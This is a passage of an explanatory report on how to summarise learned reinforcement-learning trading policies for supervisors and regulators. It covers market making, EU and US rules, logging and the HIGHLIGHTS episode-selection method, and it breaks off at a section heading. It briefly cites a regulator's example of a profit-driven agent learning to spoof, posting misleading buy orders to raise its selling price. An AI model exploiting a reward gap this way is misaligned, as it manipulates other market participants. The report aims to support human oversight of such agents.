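# Summarising learned trading policies for human supervisors and market regulators

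## What a learned trading policy is and why it needs summarising

A learned trading policy is the rule that a program trained through machine learning uses to choose its orders in a financial market. Training stores the rule in the numerical parameters of a model, usually a neural network, so nobody has written it down. A policy summary is a short account of how the program behaves across the situations it meets. Its readers are the staff who supervise the program inside the firm and the regulators who oversee the market. Researchers have tested most methods of making such summaries on games and grid worlds, and only a few on trading.

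### Order books, market making and execution

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, according to the widely used survey *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The book lists the waiting buy and sell orders for an instrument, sorted by price. A limit order sets a price and stays in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately against the best orders on the other side. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks, and quantities come in lots. The bid is the highest buying price in the book, and the ask is the lowest selling price. The spread is the gap between them, and the mid-price is the point halfway between them. Depth is the quantity waiting at each price.

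Gould and colleagues describe a small order book in which the bid is $1.50 and the ask is $1.53. Buyers want only two lots at $1.50, so someone who sells four at once gets $1.50 for two of them, $1.49 for the third and $1.48 for the last. The seller's average price is below the quoted bid, and the sale lowers the bid to $1.48, which widens the spread from three cents to five for whoever trades next. In a thin book, the same sale would get a worse price and widen the spread more.

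A market maker keeps a buy order and a sell order (its quotes) in the order book at the same time and earns the spread when other traders accept both. It also builds up holdings, called inventory, which can lose value before it sells them. Some of the traders it deals with know more about the asset than it does, a hazard economists call adverse selection.

In order execution, a client has already decided to buy or sell a certain quantity, and a broker has to complete the trade within a set time at a price that compares well with some benchmark. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes a system for this task that the Canadian bank RBC built with reinforcement learning.

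### How a program learns to trade

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a simulated or real market, receives a score, called the reward, for the result, and shifts towards actions that have scored well. The information it takes into account at each decision is the state, and the policy is the rule that gives its action in each state. Chan and Shelton were the first to treat market making as a reinforcement learning problem, in 2001, according to *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026). Their agent's state covered its inventory, the imbalance between buy and sell orders, the spread and recent price changes. Its actions set the prices and sizes of its quotes, and its reward combined profit with a penalty for inventory.

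One more quantity matters for summaries. The action value, or Q-value, is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then } \pi\right]$$

Here $r_0, r_1, \dots$ are the successive rewards, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The further apart the action values in a state are, the more reward the agent can expect to lose by choosing the wrong action. Some agents learn action values and pick the action with the highest one. Others learn the policy directly, and anyone who wants action values from them may have to estimate these separately.

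A recent design gives an idea of how large a policy can get. The agent in Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, observes the best prices, the volumes at several price levels, the latest price move and the flow of trades, new orders and cancellations. It also tracks the time, its inventory, and the price level, size and queue position of each of its own resting orders. Its action divides a fixed number of lots among buying at market, selling at market, resting orders at several prices on each side, and keeping lots out of the market. In the paper's small illustration, with five lots and three price levels, each lot has nine possible places, which makes 1,287 different actions at every decision. The reward at step $n$ is

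$$r_n=\frac{1}{M}\Big(c_n+(I_{n+1}p_{n+1}-I_np_n)-\lambda|I_{n+1}|\Big)$$

where $M$ is the number of lots available, $c_n$ the cash from trades, $I$ the inventory, $p$ the mid-price and $\lambda$ the penalty for holding inventory. A larger $\lambda$ makes profits steadier and, on average, smaller.

A supervisor could understand that formula and still not know what the agent does when the spread doubles, because the reward only sets the goal of training, and the policy is the behaviour that training produces. The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, explains in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* that, unlike with ordinary software, the programmer gives the model a list of actions but does not know in advance which one it will take. Its later study, *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), gives the example of an agent with shares to sell, which may discover that posting buy orders first draws in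 other buyers and improves its selling price. Regulators call this spoofing and treat it as manipulation, but a reward based only on profit does not penalise it.

### An agent at Hudson River Trading

*Intern Spotlight*, published by the trading firm Hudson River Trading on 4 September 2026, describes an execution agent that interns trained on simulated days built from historical market data. For each stock and day, the agent has a target position based on a long-term forecast, and it may trade only towards that target. Its inputs are a forecast of the short-term price return, the quantity still to trade and the time left, and its output is a single number, the quantity to trade now.

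The interns first wrote a rule by hand as a benchmark. When the forecast favours trading, the rule trades the remaining quantity divided by the remaining time. It trades everything left when time is running out, which means that this ratio exceeds a threshold that rises with the stock's volatility. Otherwise it does nothing. A risk controller can read this in half a minute and work out what the program will do at any point in the day.

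One training method, Soft Actor-Critic, produced policies in which a small change in the state could cause a large change in the action. In plots, the boundaries between trading and waiting had spikes that the interns could not clearly explain, and they concluded that the policy had most likely fitted noise in the data. Starting the training episodes from random states did not fix the problem. A second method, Proximal Policy Optimization, gave clean boundaries. The interns then added memory to that agent, because a good decision in this market requires more than the latest observation.

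The agent with memory earned the most simulated profit, followed by the same method without memory, Soft Actor-Critic, and the hand-written rule. This order held across a range of accuracies for the short-term forecast. The hand-written rule, the only one of the four that needs no summary, therefore earned the least. The most profitable agent is probably the hardest to draw because its actions also depend on earlier observations. Profit was also an incomplete guide because the learned agents did not always reach their target position. Proximal Policy Optimization tended to stop short, which a client would want to know before hearing about neural networks.

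This was an intern project with a deliberately simplified task, so it is weak evidence of how the firm trades live. But noise is a problem beyond this project. Hudson River Trading's *Machine Learning at HRT* calls deep learning core to the firm's trading and warns that market data contain very little signal, which makes overfitting easy.

Reinforcement learning is used in live trading, but unevenly. The AFM found no live use of it when it surveyed a sample of Dutch high-frequency firms in 2022. The firms' models predicted prices, and hard-coded instructions turned the predictions into orders. RBC's Aiden, however, is live for equities, according to the trade press article *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*. Drawing on discussions with practitioners, *AI in Trading* (2026), by the wholesale markets industry body the Financial Markets Standards Board, reports that most AI in trading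 supplies inputs to larger systems and that none of it runs with full autonomy. It includes market-making agents that adjust their own quotes with little human input as an illustrative scenario.

### Explaining one decision and summarising a policy

Much research on explaining such agents deals with single decisions. *STACHE* (2025), for instance, explains one action in one state by finding the neighbouring states in which the agent would act the same way and the features of the state to which the decision is most sensitive. This is the right kind of explanation after an accident, as in the paper's motivating example, where a taxi agent that generally performs well suddenly turns into a wall.

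An explanation of a single decision is less useful to someone deciding whether the agent may run tomorrow. An agent that makes hundreds of decisions a day would yield hundreds of explanations, each correct about one decision, and the reader would still have to find the pattern in them. A policy summary is an attempt to state that pattern. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and separates explaining single decisions from summarising policies, with explanations of a particular sequence of actions as a category between them.

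Policy summaries come in three forms: selected episodes, simple rules and prose. Selected episodes are short stretches of recorded behaviour, chosen because they are informative. Saulières counts 13 works that build summaries from sequences and eight that use single critical states. Simple rules come from a surrogate, a small model such as a decision tree or a linear formula that researchers train to imitate the policy. The survey lists 34 works of this kind, half of them using decision trees. Prose is rarer. In one approach that Saulières describes, an algorithm groups similar states together and attaches a sentence in ordinary language to each group. (The survey itself reserves the term "policy summary" for a narrower class that leaves out surrogates, but a risk controller has no reason to care about that boundary.)

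An episode shows what the agent really did, but the reader has to guess in which other situations it would behave the same way. A rule covers situations that nobody recorded, but it can be wrong about them. Prose is the quickest to read and the easiest to make vague. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) calls explaining whole policies a less mature area. It objects that summaries made by clustering often rest on a limited set of recorded runs, with no formal check on how closely they match the policy or whether they hold in new situations.

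Many practitioners doubt that the effort is worthwhile. Trading firms told the AFM that what matters is the orders an algorithm sends, not how it arrived at them, and that monitoring its conduct is enough. FMSB similarly argues that attempts to explain the inner workings of complex models will hit practical limits, so firms should concentrate on monitoring outputs and on independent controls, such as caps on price, order size and position. This is a good argument against explaining a model's inner workings, but it has less force against a policy summary, which also describes outputs and need not mention the inside of the model. Monitoring also covers only what has already happened, whereas a supervisor who approves an agent must judge how it will behave in market conditions it has not yet faced. A cap on order size does nothing when the agent fails to place an order. The AFM replied that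 when an algorithm seems to cause disorderly trading, somebody has to be able to explain its behaviour so that others can judge whether it was legitimate.

### The readers

The trader in charge of the agent is the reader who works most closely with it. The trader knows the instrument well and has a sense of how the agent normally behaves, but may not know much about machine learning. When something looks wrong on the screen, the trader has seconds to decide whether to switch the agent off, so they must already have read and understood the summary.

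A risk controller, who does not report to the trader, watches the same agent in real time, often alongside many other agents. The controller understands limits, exposures and losses, but has perhaps a few minutes for each agent. A summary helps the controller by plainly stating the conditions under which the agent changes its behaviour.

Compliance officers have more time, typically hours or days before a launch or after an alert. They know the law of market abuse, but their technical knowledge varies widely, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined firms that trade with their own money. At some firms, compliance staff had very strong technical knowledge and challenged the trading side well, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*. At others, they lacked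 that knowledge or took too little part in the process, which limited their ability to challenge, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports. A summary that only the stronger group can follow does not help the firms where the outside check on the trading desk is weakest.

The regulator is the public authority that oversees the firm and the market. An inquiry may last months, but the regulator divides that time among many firms, each with many algorithms, and does not work with any of them daily. Some of its staff are specialists, but its information about the agent is mostly second-hand. The FCA's review of ten firms relied on requested data and meetings, and the AFM's 2022 investigation relied on questionnaires followed by interviews. CFA Institute's *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a brief for investment professionals,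 suggests that regulators could also use machine learning to infer a trader's objectives from its stream of orders. They could then compare those objectives with the firm's account, though the inferred objectives would also be estimates.

None of these readers can shift responsibility to the model. The AFM says firms remain fully accountable for what their self-learning systems do, and FMSB wants every market-making agent to have one named owner for its code and another for its use.

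### The example agent

The example agent is an invented market maker that makes 200 decisions a day for 500 days, or 100,000 in all. Its behaviour depends on the market as follows.

| Market | Days | Decisions | What the agent does | Cost of a wrong action |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Calm | 490 | 98,000 | Quotes on both sides of the book | €1 |
| Volatile | 9 | 1,800 | Quotes only on the side that reduces its holdings | €10 |
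| Stressed (spread of 5 ticks or more) | 1 | 200 | Withdraws its quotes and sells its holdings at market | €500 |

The example agent's behaviours are simpler than a real agent's, but they have real counterparts. When the market maker in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) reaches its inventory limit, it quotes only on the side that reduces its inventory. Its designers imposed this restriction, whereas the example agent learned to quote on one side. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* also gives its market maker actions for quoting on one side and for not trading.

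Suppose the firm's draft summary of the example agent reads: "The agent quotes on both sides of the book. When the market turns volatile, it quotes only on the side that reduces its holdings." This is accurate for the days it describes but leaves out stressed markets, when the agent removes its quotes from an already thin book and then sells into what remains, as the impatient seller did in the four-lot example. Most readers will assume a stressed market is just a very volatile one and conclude that the one-sided quoting continues. A regulator would care because, as in FMSB's scenario, if several firms run agents with similar strategies, the agents may all withdraw at the same moment and turn a price move into a sharp dislocation.

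## Settling what the summary must let its reader decide

Whether the gap in that draft matters depends on what its readers have to decide, much of which is set by law in Europe. A firm that trades by algorithm must describe its strategies to the authorities on request, make sure its compliance staff understand them, review them every year and monitor them in real time. These laws do not specifically address AI, so regulators have spent the past few years working out how the duties apply when an algorithm's rule was learned rather than written by a person. The evidence consists of legal texts, guidance and regulators' reviews of firms. It can establish what a summary is for, but it includes no test of a summary on a reader.

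### What an authority can ask for

The central provision is Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's 2014 law on investment firms and markets. It lets the authority in a firm's home country require the firm, regularly or as a one-off, to describe the nature of its algorithmic trading strategies and provide details of its system's limits, its main compliance and risk controls, and its tests. The authority may ask for more information at any time. If the firm trades on a venue abroad, the authority there can obtain the same material through the home authority.

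The firm can hand over existing documents for most of this, because its limits, controls and test results are written down whether the algorithm is a formula or a neural network. The description of the strategy is harder to supply. A firm with a hand-written rule, like the interns' benchmark at Hudson River Trading, can send the rule itself, but a firm with a learned policy has to work out the description from the agent's behaviour. That description is a policy summary, whatever the firm calls it. Legally, the firm only has to describe the "nature" of the strategy, so it might try to answer with just the words "market making", and an authority that wants more has to know what to ask for.

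Article 17 also requires market makers, defined as firms that post simultaneous, firm buy and sell quotes of similar size at competitive prices, to sign an agreement with the trading venue. They must quote continuously for a set proportion of the venue's trading hours, except in exceptional circumstances. The law left the list of these circumstances to later technical standards, but required it to include extreme volatility and conditions that conflict with the firm's ability to manage its risks prudently.

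Suppose the example agent's firm has signed such an agreement. The agent posts no two-way quotes on its nine volatile days and one stressed day, 2% of the total. The firm could meet a very demanding quota if the venue averages over the whole period, but if the venue counts day by day, the firm misses any quota on those ten days unless the circumstances were exceptional. A spread of five ticks may or may not qualify. A compliance officer who has only the draft summary cannot judge whether the firm complies, because the draft omits one of the ten days and describes the other nine only as "volatile", with no number.

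### What the firm's own staff must know

The details are in technical standards known as RTS 6, which the European Commission adopted as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 19.7.2016* (2016) and which became law as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Article 2 requires firms to ensure that compliance staff have "at least a general understanding" of how the trading algorithms operate and stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail. Under Article 3, risk and compliance staff also need enough knowledge to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, set a higher standard for the firm as a whole, which should gain a full understanding of its algorithms and their risks through regular self-assessment.

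A policy summary can reasonably aim to give its reader a general understanding of the policy, but a full understanding requires access to the model, the test results and the people who built it.

Article 9 requires firms to carry out the self-assessment every year. The risk management function writes a validation report on the firm's algorithms, strategies and controls, with help from technical staff. Internal audit checks the report, and senior management approves it. Most of the people who handle the report did not build the agent, and some will first learn about the agent from it.

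Article 5 requires the firm's development and testing methods to ensure, before launch, that the algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner, keeps working effectively in stressed markets and can be switched off in those markets if necessary. "Unintended" is hard to apply to a learned policy, because the firm chose the reward rather than the behaviour. The example agent sells its holdings at market when the spread reaches five ticks, and nobody at its firm may have intended that. The risk controller might or might not approve, but someone has to show them the behaviour first. Showing the controller such behaviour may be the most useful thing a summary can do before launch.

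Once the agent is live, Article 16 requires real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by a risk function that does not report to the trader. Their system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it and help them identify "unanticipated" trading. They can identify such trading only if they know what to expect from the agent.

On the example agent's stressed day, the trader first sees that the quotes have vanished. A trader who has read only the draft summary will probably suspect a technical fault, while one who knows the policy will expect sales at market to follow and will know that the firm's emergency switch may not help much. RTS 6 calls this switch the kill functionality and defines it as the ability to cancel unexecuted orders immediately. By then the agent has no resting orders to cancel, and the market orders that do the damage execute immediately,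 so the trader has to stop the agent itself. Article 14 also requires the firm to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, so somebody has to know what happens to the holdings it leaves behind.

### How firms have met these duties

When the AFM surveyed Dutch high-frequency firms in 2022, 80% to 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures contained some machine learning. The models ranged from linear regression to neural networks and often had hundreds or thousands of inputs, many of them variations on the same few facts about the order book. Firms regularly updated the weights on these inputs, which could change how the algorithm behaved.

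Because these models only predicted prices, they were easier to describe than a policy that picks its own actions. The AFM still listed several parts of RTS 6 that poor explainability might affect: the general understanding required of compliance staff, the skills required of risk staff, the ban on unintended behaviour, the testing rules and the automated surveillance for manipulation. The AFM considered that a general understanding of such an algorithm arguably includes the basics of machine learning, such as what changes when a firm replaces a linear regression with a neural network.

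The AFM also accepted part of the firms' case that only outputs matter. It thought it might be difficult or even impossible to know from the model alone how an algorithm will trade, but saw this as a reason for more work before launch. If only the output can be judged, a firm may have to map how the algorithm behaves in all relevant circumstances and define when that behaviour is disorderly or unintended. The AFM added that surveillance after the fact does not relieve the firm of this responsibility. It quoted a 2020 paper by Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey, which proposed shifting supervisors' attention from how a model was developed to its behaviour and outcomes. A map of behaviour across circumstances comes close to a policy summary, though the AFM had testing in mind and did not ask for a short document.

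In 2025 the FCA reviewed ten firms against the version of RTS 6 that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Many of the firms had a detailed inventory of their algorithms, which the FCA listed as good practice. The entries described each algorithm's objective, "ie its intended behaviour", and named its owner, approved operators and markets. Some also gave its risk limits.

The FCA's phrase joins the objective and the behaviour, which can differ in a learned algorithm, unlike a programmed one. A firm could truthfully describe the example agent in its algorithm inventory as one that "earns the spread while limiting inventory" without explaining how it behaves on the stressed day. A firm that already keeps such an inventory can put the policy summary next to the objective, under a separate heading.

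The review also found that compliance staff at some firms challenged developers during deployment on how the algorithm would behave in the market, and such a summary should help people ask that kind of question. But some firms looked more closely at conduct risks, such as market abuse, in surveillance after trading than in tests before launch. This is the wrong priority for an agent that learns its own tactics, because the firm would first see a manipulative tactic when the agent used it on other traders.

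The pressure on firms to improve has been fairly light. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator asked two firms to formally confirm that they would make progress (an "attestation"). It sent no further data requests between the end of the review and its reply in September 2025.

### ESMA's briefing of February 2026

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and Nordic share prices plunged for a few minutes. This flash crash prompted the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), and its national counterparts to examine firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading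 in the EU*, which ESMA (2026) published on 26 February, draws on that work. Much of the briefing concerns limits on order size and price, which should have caught the trader's typing error. It also defines several terms that MiFID II and RTS 6 had left open, two of which bear directly on policy summaries.

ESMA defines a trading strategy as the logic by which one or more algorithms make decisions on their own in pursuit of a specified trading objective. A strategy must result in observable trading behaviour, and it must be testable and distinguishable from other strategies. ESMA wanted a common definition because some firms bundle many instruments and venues into one strategy while others claim to have thousands, and both practices make it hard for supervisors to trace disorderly trading to its source.

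The definition suits learned policies because it is based on objectives and observable behaviour and does not require rules that a person can read. It is harder to apply to the example agent. The agent has one objective and one model, which suggests one strategy, but on the stressed day it stops making markets and liquidates its holdings. A supervisor tracing a sudden fall in prices would not think to look under "market making". The simplest solution is to keep one entry for the strategy and require the summary to list every behaviour that an outsider would take for a different strategy.

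The other term is material change. ESMA counts a modification as material if it could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how risky it is or whether it complies with the rules. Firms must record, date and approve every such change, and must test again afterwards. ESMA then lists changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting:

- new decision rules for price, timing or quantity
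- different order types, slicing or routing
- new instruments, venues or asset classes
- changed risk thresholds, alerts or kill-switch logic
- new data feeds, suppliers or access arrangements
- retraining or modifying machine learning components

The last item is ESMA's answer to the AFM's 2023 question of whether a retrained algorithm is a new algorithm, but it is a little less strict than it looks. Testing after a material change is compulsory, while considering a retest after an item on the list is good practice, so a firm could argue that a particular retraining changed nothing of substance. To do so, it must show that the agent behaves as before, which requires a description of its behaviour before and after retraining. The law already requires part of this information. RTS 6 requires a record of the nature of each material change to the software, and firms must tell the trader in charge,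 compliance and risk management about any change in what their systems do.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the firm retrains the example agent every month, and each retraining takes a tenth of a tick off the average spread at which the agent withdraws. Someone who compares each version with the one before will see almost no difference. After 20 months the agent withdraws at three ticks instead of five, presumably on many more days than one in 500, and no single retraining has triggered a test. A reader can catch this only if the summary compares the current agent with the last version the firm fully tested.

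A model's behaviour can change even if the firm never retrains it. The AFM points out in *AI in Capital Markets* that a self-learning algorithm's actions may drift because the data or the market has changed, even though the code has not. ESMA's definition depends on a modification, so it does not obviously cover this case. A summary should therefore give the period of trading it describes as well as the version of the model.

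### How explainable, and how binding

ESMA derives its position on explainability from Article 2 of RTS 6, under which compliance staff need a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. It concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. It also says national authorities should check how firms' annual self-assessments deal with AI.

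This reasoning at least identifies the audience. A table of weights for a network with a thousand inputs would not give a compliance officer a general understanding of the policy. But ESMA does not specify how to measure "adequately", including how often the explanation must be right, in which markets, or who should check it. A firm could present a fluent account that is correct on 499 days out of 500 and believe in good faith that it had done what ESMA asked.

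The briefing is also nonbinding. ESMA (2026) announced it as a tool that complements existing requirements, and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why. The law therefore requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the algorithm, while the expectation that the algorithm be explainable is a regulator's reading of that duty. The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap for now. It imposes strict obligations on high-risk systems, but ESMA notes that AI-based trading is not on the high-risk list, which is reviewed every year. A trading system could still face the Act's lighter transparency rules if its makers intend it to interact directly with people, which a market-making agent normally does not do.

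How much a nonbinding text matters depends on the national authority that applies it. The Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is a short notice announcing the briefing. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, went much further in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), published on 1 April. It will build ESMA's recommendations into its supervision. It expects firms to ensure that their algorithms and strategies are explainable and auditable and do not behave in unintended ways. It also wants each firm to define consistently what counts as an algorithm and what counts as a material change. The AFM said it would check this by requesting validation reports from some firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026.

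In the same notice, the AFM stopped requiring firms to send it interim notifications under Article 17. They now need only report when they start or stop algorithmic trading on a Dutch venue. The AFM may therefore not learn that a policy has changed until it reads a validation report or asks, so the summary in that report has to cover the changes since the previous report.

The AFM has suggested that the minimum record for a self-learning algorithm should contain model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective, and a log of human interventions. Language models can produce confident errors and fill gaps in the data with plausible detail, so the AFM also said that text they write should not serve as compliance evidence unless a reader can trace it to source data and a person has reviewed it. A firm that has a language model draft its policy summary would have to meet the same condition.

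### The American contrast

US rules concentrate on the point where orders enter the market. Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with market access to keep controls that stop orders which exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous. Each broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule does not require a description of the strategy that produces the orders.

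FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, comes closer to the European approach. Its 2015 guidance, Regulatory Notice 15-09, suggests that firms keep a basic description of each algorithmic strategy so that supervisory and compliance staff can understand what it is intended to do without starting from the code. The FCA's inventories also concern intended function. FINRA requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for shares to register as securities traders, which gives examiners someone to question.

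In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed letting its staff inspect trading firms' source code. The industry objected strongly, and in 2020 the agency replaced the plan with broad principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. In a December 2024 advisory, its staff reminded the firms and exchanges the agency regulates that their existing obligations still apply when they use AI.

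American authorities can still demand records and explanations in an examination or investigation, but they have no standing rule like Article 17, which makes it normal to ask for a description of the strategy. The dispute over source code is still instructive, because the agency would have learned little from the code of a trained agent. The code contains the training procedure and the network's architecture, but the policy is encoded in the parameters. A good summary would give the regulator more information about the firm's conduct while disclosing less of its property.

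### The questions, by reader

No law lists the questions a policy summary must answer, so the list below is inferred from the duties and arranged by the decision each reader faces.

| Reader | Decision | What the summary must let the reader work out |
|---|---|---|
| Trader in charge | Whether to stop the agent after an alert | Is this normal for the agent in this market? What will it do next if conditions get worse? What happens to its holdings if I stop it? |
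| Risk controller | Whether to challenge the trader, tighten a limit or stop the agent | At what spread, volatility or inventory does it change behaviour? How much can it sell at market, and how fast? Which of its behaviours would no limit catch? |
| Compliance officer | Whether to approve a launch or a change, or report suspicious trading | What does it trade for, including any penalties in its reward? When does it stop quoting, and does the venue agreement allow that? Does it place orders that it usually cancels? What has changed since the last full test? |
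| Regulator | Whether to accept the firm's account, ask for more or intervene | What is the strategy for, and in which markets does it run? When does it withdraw? What do its withdrawal and its own trades do to the prices others get? Which version and period does the account cover? |

Four concerns recur in the table: what the agent trades for, when it changes its behaviour, when it stops, and how it affects other people's prices. The draft summary of the example agent mentions a change of behaviour but gives no threshold for it, and it leaves out the agent's objective, its withdrawal and its effect on the market. The threshold matters to all four readers and is easy to add. "When the spread reaches five ticks, the agent removes its quotes and sells its holdings at market" takes a few seconds to read, and a trader can check it against the screen.

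The firm can easily quote the agent's objective because it chose the reward, but the compliance officer mainly needs to know what that reward fails to penalise. If the example agent's reward contains profit and an inventory penalty but nothing about misleading orders, the summary should mention that omission so that the officer knows to look for orders that the agent places and quickly cancels.

The agent's effect on other people's prices is the hardest thing to summarise. Article 17 requires a firm to have controls against contributing to a disorderly market, so the firm cannot leave this question to the regulator. Yet its own records show mainly what the agent did and what the market did around the same time. If the spread widened from five ticks to nine after the example agent withdrew, some of that would have happened anyway, and the firm cannot tell how much from the logs alone. The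 summary can at least report how much of the quantity at the best prices belonged to the agent before it left, and how its sales compared with the depth that remained. A regulator can tell from those two figures whether the agent was too small to matter or made up half the book.

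## Recording the agent's behaviour and selecting representative episodes

Those two figures, like the other answers in the table, have to come from a log, which is a record of what the agent did. The firm also needs a way to pick the few episodes that a reader has time to look at. Researchers have tested ways of doing this on video games and driving simulators, with online recruits and students as the readers. For trading agents, the evidence is limited to inference from those tests and calculations for the example agent.

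### What to record at each decision

The log must record the state, action and outcome of every decision. For a simple agent, each record is a short row. The trading agent in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) receives the time, prices and trading volumes, then buys one unit, sells one unit short or does nothing. Its reward depends only on the next price change. For example, if it sells short at €101 and the price falls to €100, it earns €1.

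If an agent has memory, each row of the log also needs to include the history the agent uses. The history-aware agents in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) base each decision on the current market, the prices they have seen so far in the episode and their own earlier trades. Such an agent can act differently in two markets that look identical at that moment, and without the history in the log, the difference looks like chance or a fault.

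A market maker's log should also contain its own resting orders, and the market data should include every order and cancellation, not just a snapshot every second. Orders can appear and disappear between snapshots, and a compliance officer needs to see these to find out whether the agent usually cancels the orders it places.

Firms can easily forget to log the agent's action values. Most methods for selecting episodes need these values for the actions the agent rejected as well as the one it took, and after retraining the agent, a firm can't recompute them unless it has kept the old model. The firm should also record both the order the agent chose and the order that reached the market, because a cap on price or size may have changed or blocked the agent's order. Otherwise the summary describes the combined behaviour of the agent and its limits, and it becomes wrong when somebody relaxes a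 limit.

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) used only a few kinds of data. They counted how often an agent visited each state, took each action there and moved to each following state, and they recorded the agent's own estimates of how much reward to expect. Their agents played a game with few distinct states. An order book almost never repeats exactly, so a trading firm would have to group similar states, for instance by spread and inventory, before counting them.

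### How long the log has to run

Sequeira and Gervasio let the user choose when to record the agent's behaviour. They point out that data from training include difficulties the agent may since have overcome, while data collected afterwards better represent its finished policy. For a trading firm, both sets of data may also lack the most important days.

Suppose stressed days arrive independently and each trading day has a 1 in 500 chance of being one. The probability that a 250-day log, roughly a year of trading, contains no stressed day is

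$$\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^{250}\approx 0.61$$

The firm will probably have no record of how its agent behaves under stress. To have a 95% chance of capturing at least one stressed day, it would need to record 1,497 trading days, or about six years.

A log of 250 trading days with no stressed days is too short to show that such days are very rare. The highest daily probability $p$ still compatible with the log at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^{250}=0.05$, which gives $p\approx 0.012$, or about three stressed days a year.

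Assuming that stressed days occur independently is also optimistic, because market turmoil often lasts more than a day. If stressed days came in pairs but their average number stayed the same, the chance of a year without any would rise from 61% to about 78%.

A longer log helps, but it mixes versions of the agent. If the firm retrains the example agent every month, six years of data cover about 72 versions, all but one of them obsolete. The firm could instead run the current version on old market data. But the traders in that data cannot react to new orders, so the replay shows what the agent would have done but not how its sales would have affected prices.

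The recording period limits everything the firm later builds from the log. If the log contains no stressed days, a decision tree fitted to it and a written account based on it will both lack evidence of how the agent behaves on such days. Checking either against a held-back part of the log will not reveal the gap, because that part contains no stressed days either. The summary should therefore give the widest spread and the highest volatility in the log, so that readers know how extreme the recorded conditions were.

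### How HIGHLIGHTS selects episodes

In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) proposed the method that later work usually uses for comparison. Saulières uses it to illustrate summaries made of episodes, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline for testing summaries in prose. Amir and Amir compare it to the video reels that sports scouts make of players, but those reels tend to show only successes, whereas they wanted to show the important moments whether or not the agent did well.

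The method rests on state importance, the gap between the best and the worst action value in a state:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If every action leads to much the same reward, the gap is small and the state is not worth a reader's time.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the trained agent in simulation, calculates $I(s)$ at every step and keeps a list of the most important states so far, which had five places in the experiments. A new state takes a free place if there is one, and otherwise replaces the least important state on the list if its own importance is higher. The method saves each listed state as a clip with the 29 states before it and the ten after, because a single frame means little without context. After adding a state, it ignores the next 50 so that the clips do not overlap. The five clips still on the list after 50 simulated games are the summary.

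The most important states are often similar, which makes the five clips repetitive. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state on the list, rather than the least important one, and replaces that similar state only if the new one is more important. A less important clip can stay on the list as long as no similar state is more important.

Amir and Amir tested both versions on people recruited online. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents' scores averaged about 2,300, 2,700 and 3,800. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose which agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus for choosing the better player.

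In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips of the agent's first moves, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The clips of first moves misled people about the best agent, perhaps because it took more risks early in the game. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only in the medium-difficulty comparison. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS had a clearer advantage over random clips. When the two agents were hardest to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high with the diversity variant as with the basic version, but the variant made no significant difference in the easier comparisons.

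Participants' confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In the medium comparison of the first experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no surer of their choice. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary are unaware of what it leaves out, so a risk controller's opinion that a summary "seems complete" may be unreliable. The task was also easier than a supervisor's, because participants had to say which agent played better but did not have to predict what an agent would do in situations the clips had not shown.

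### Five clips of the example agent

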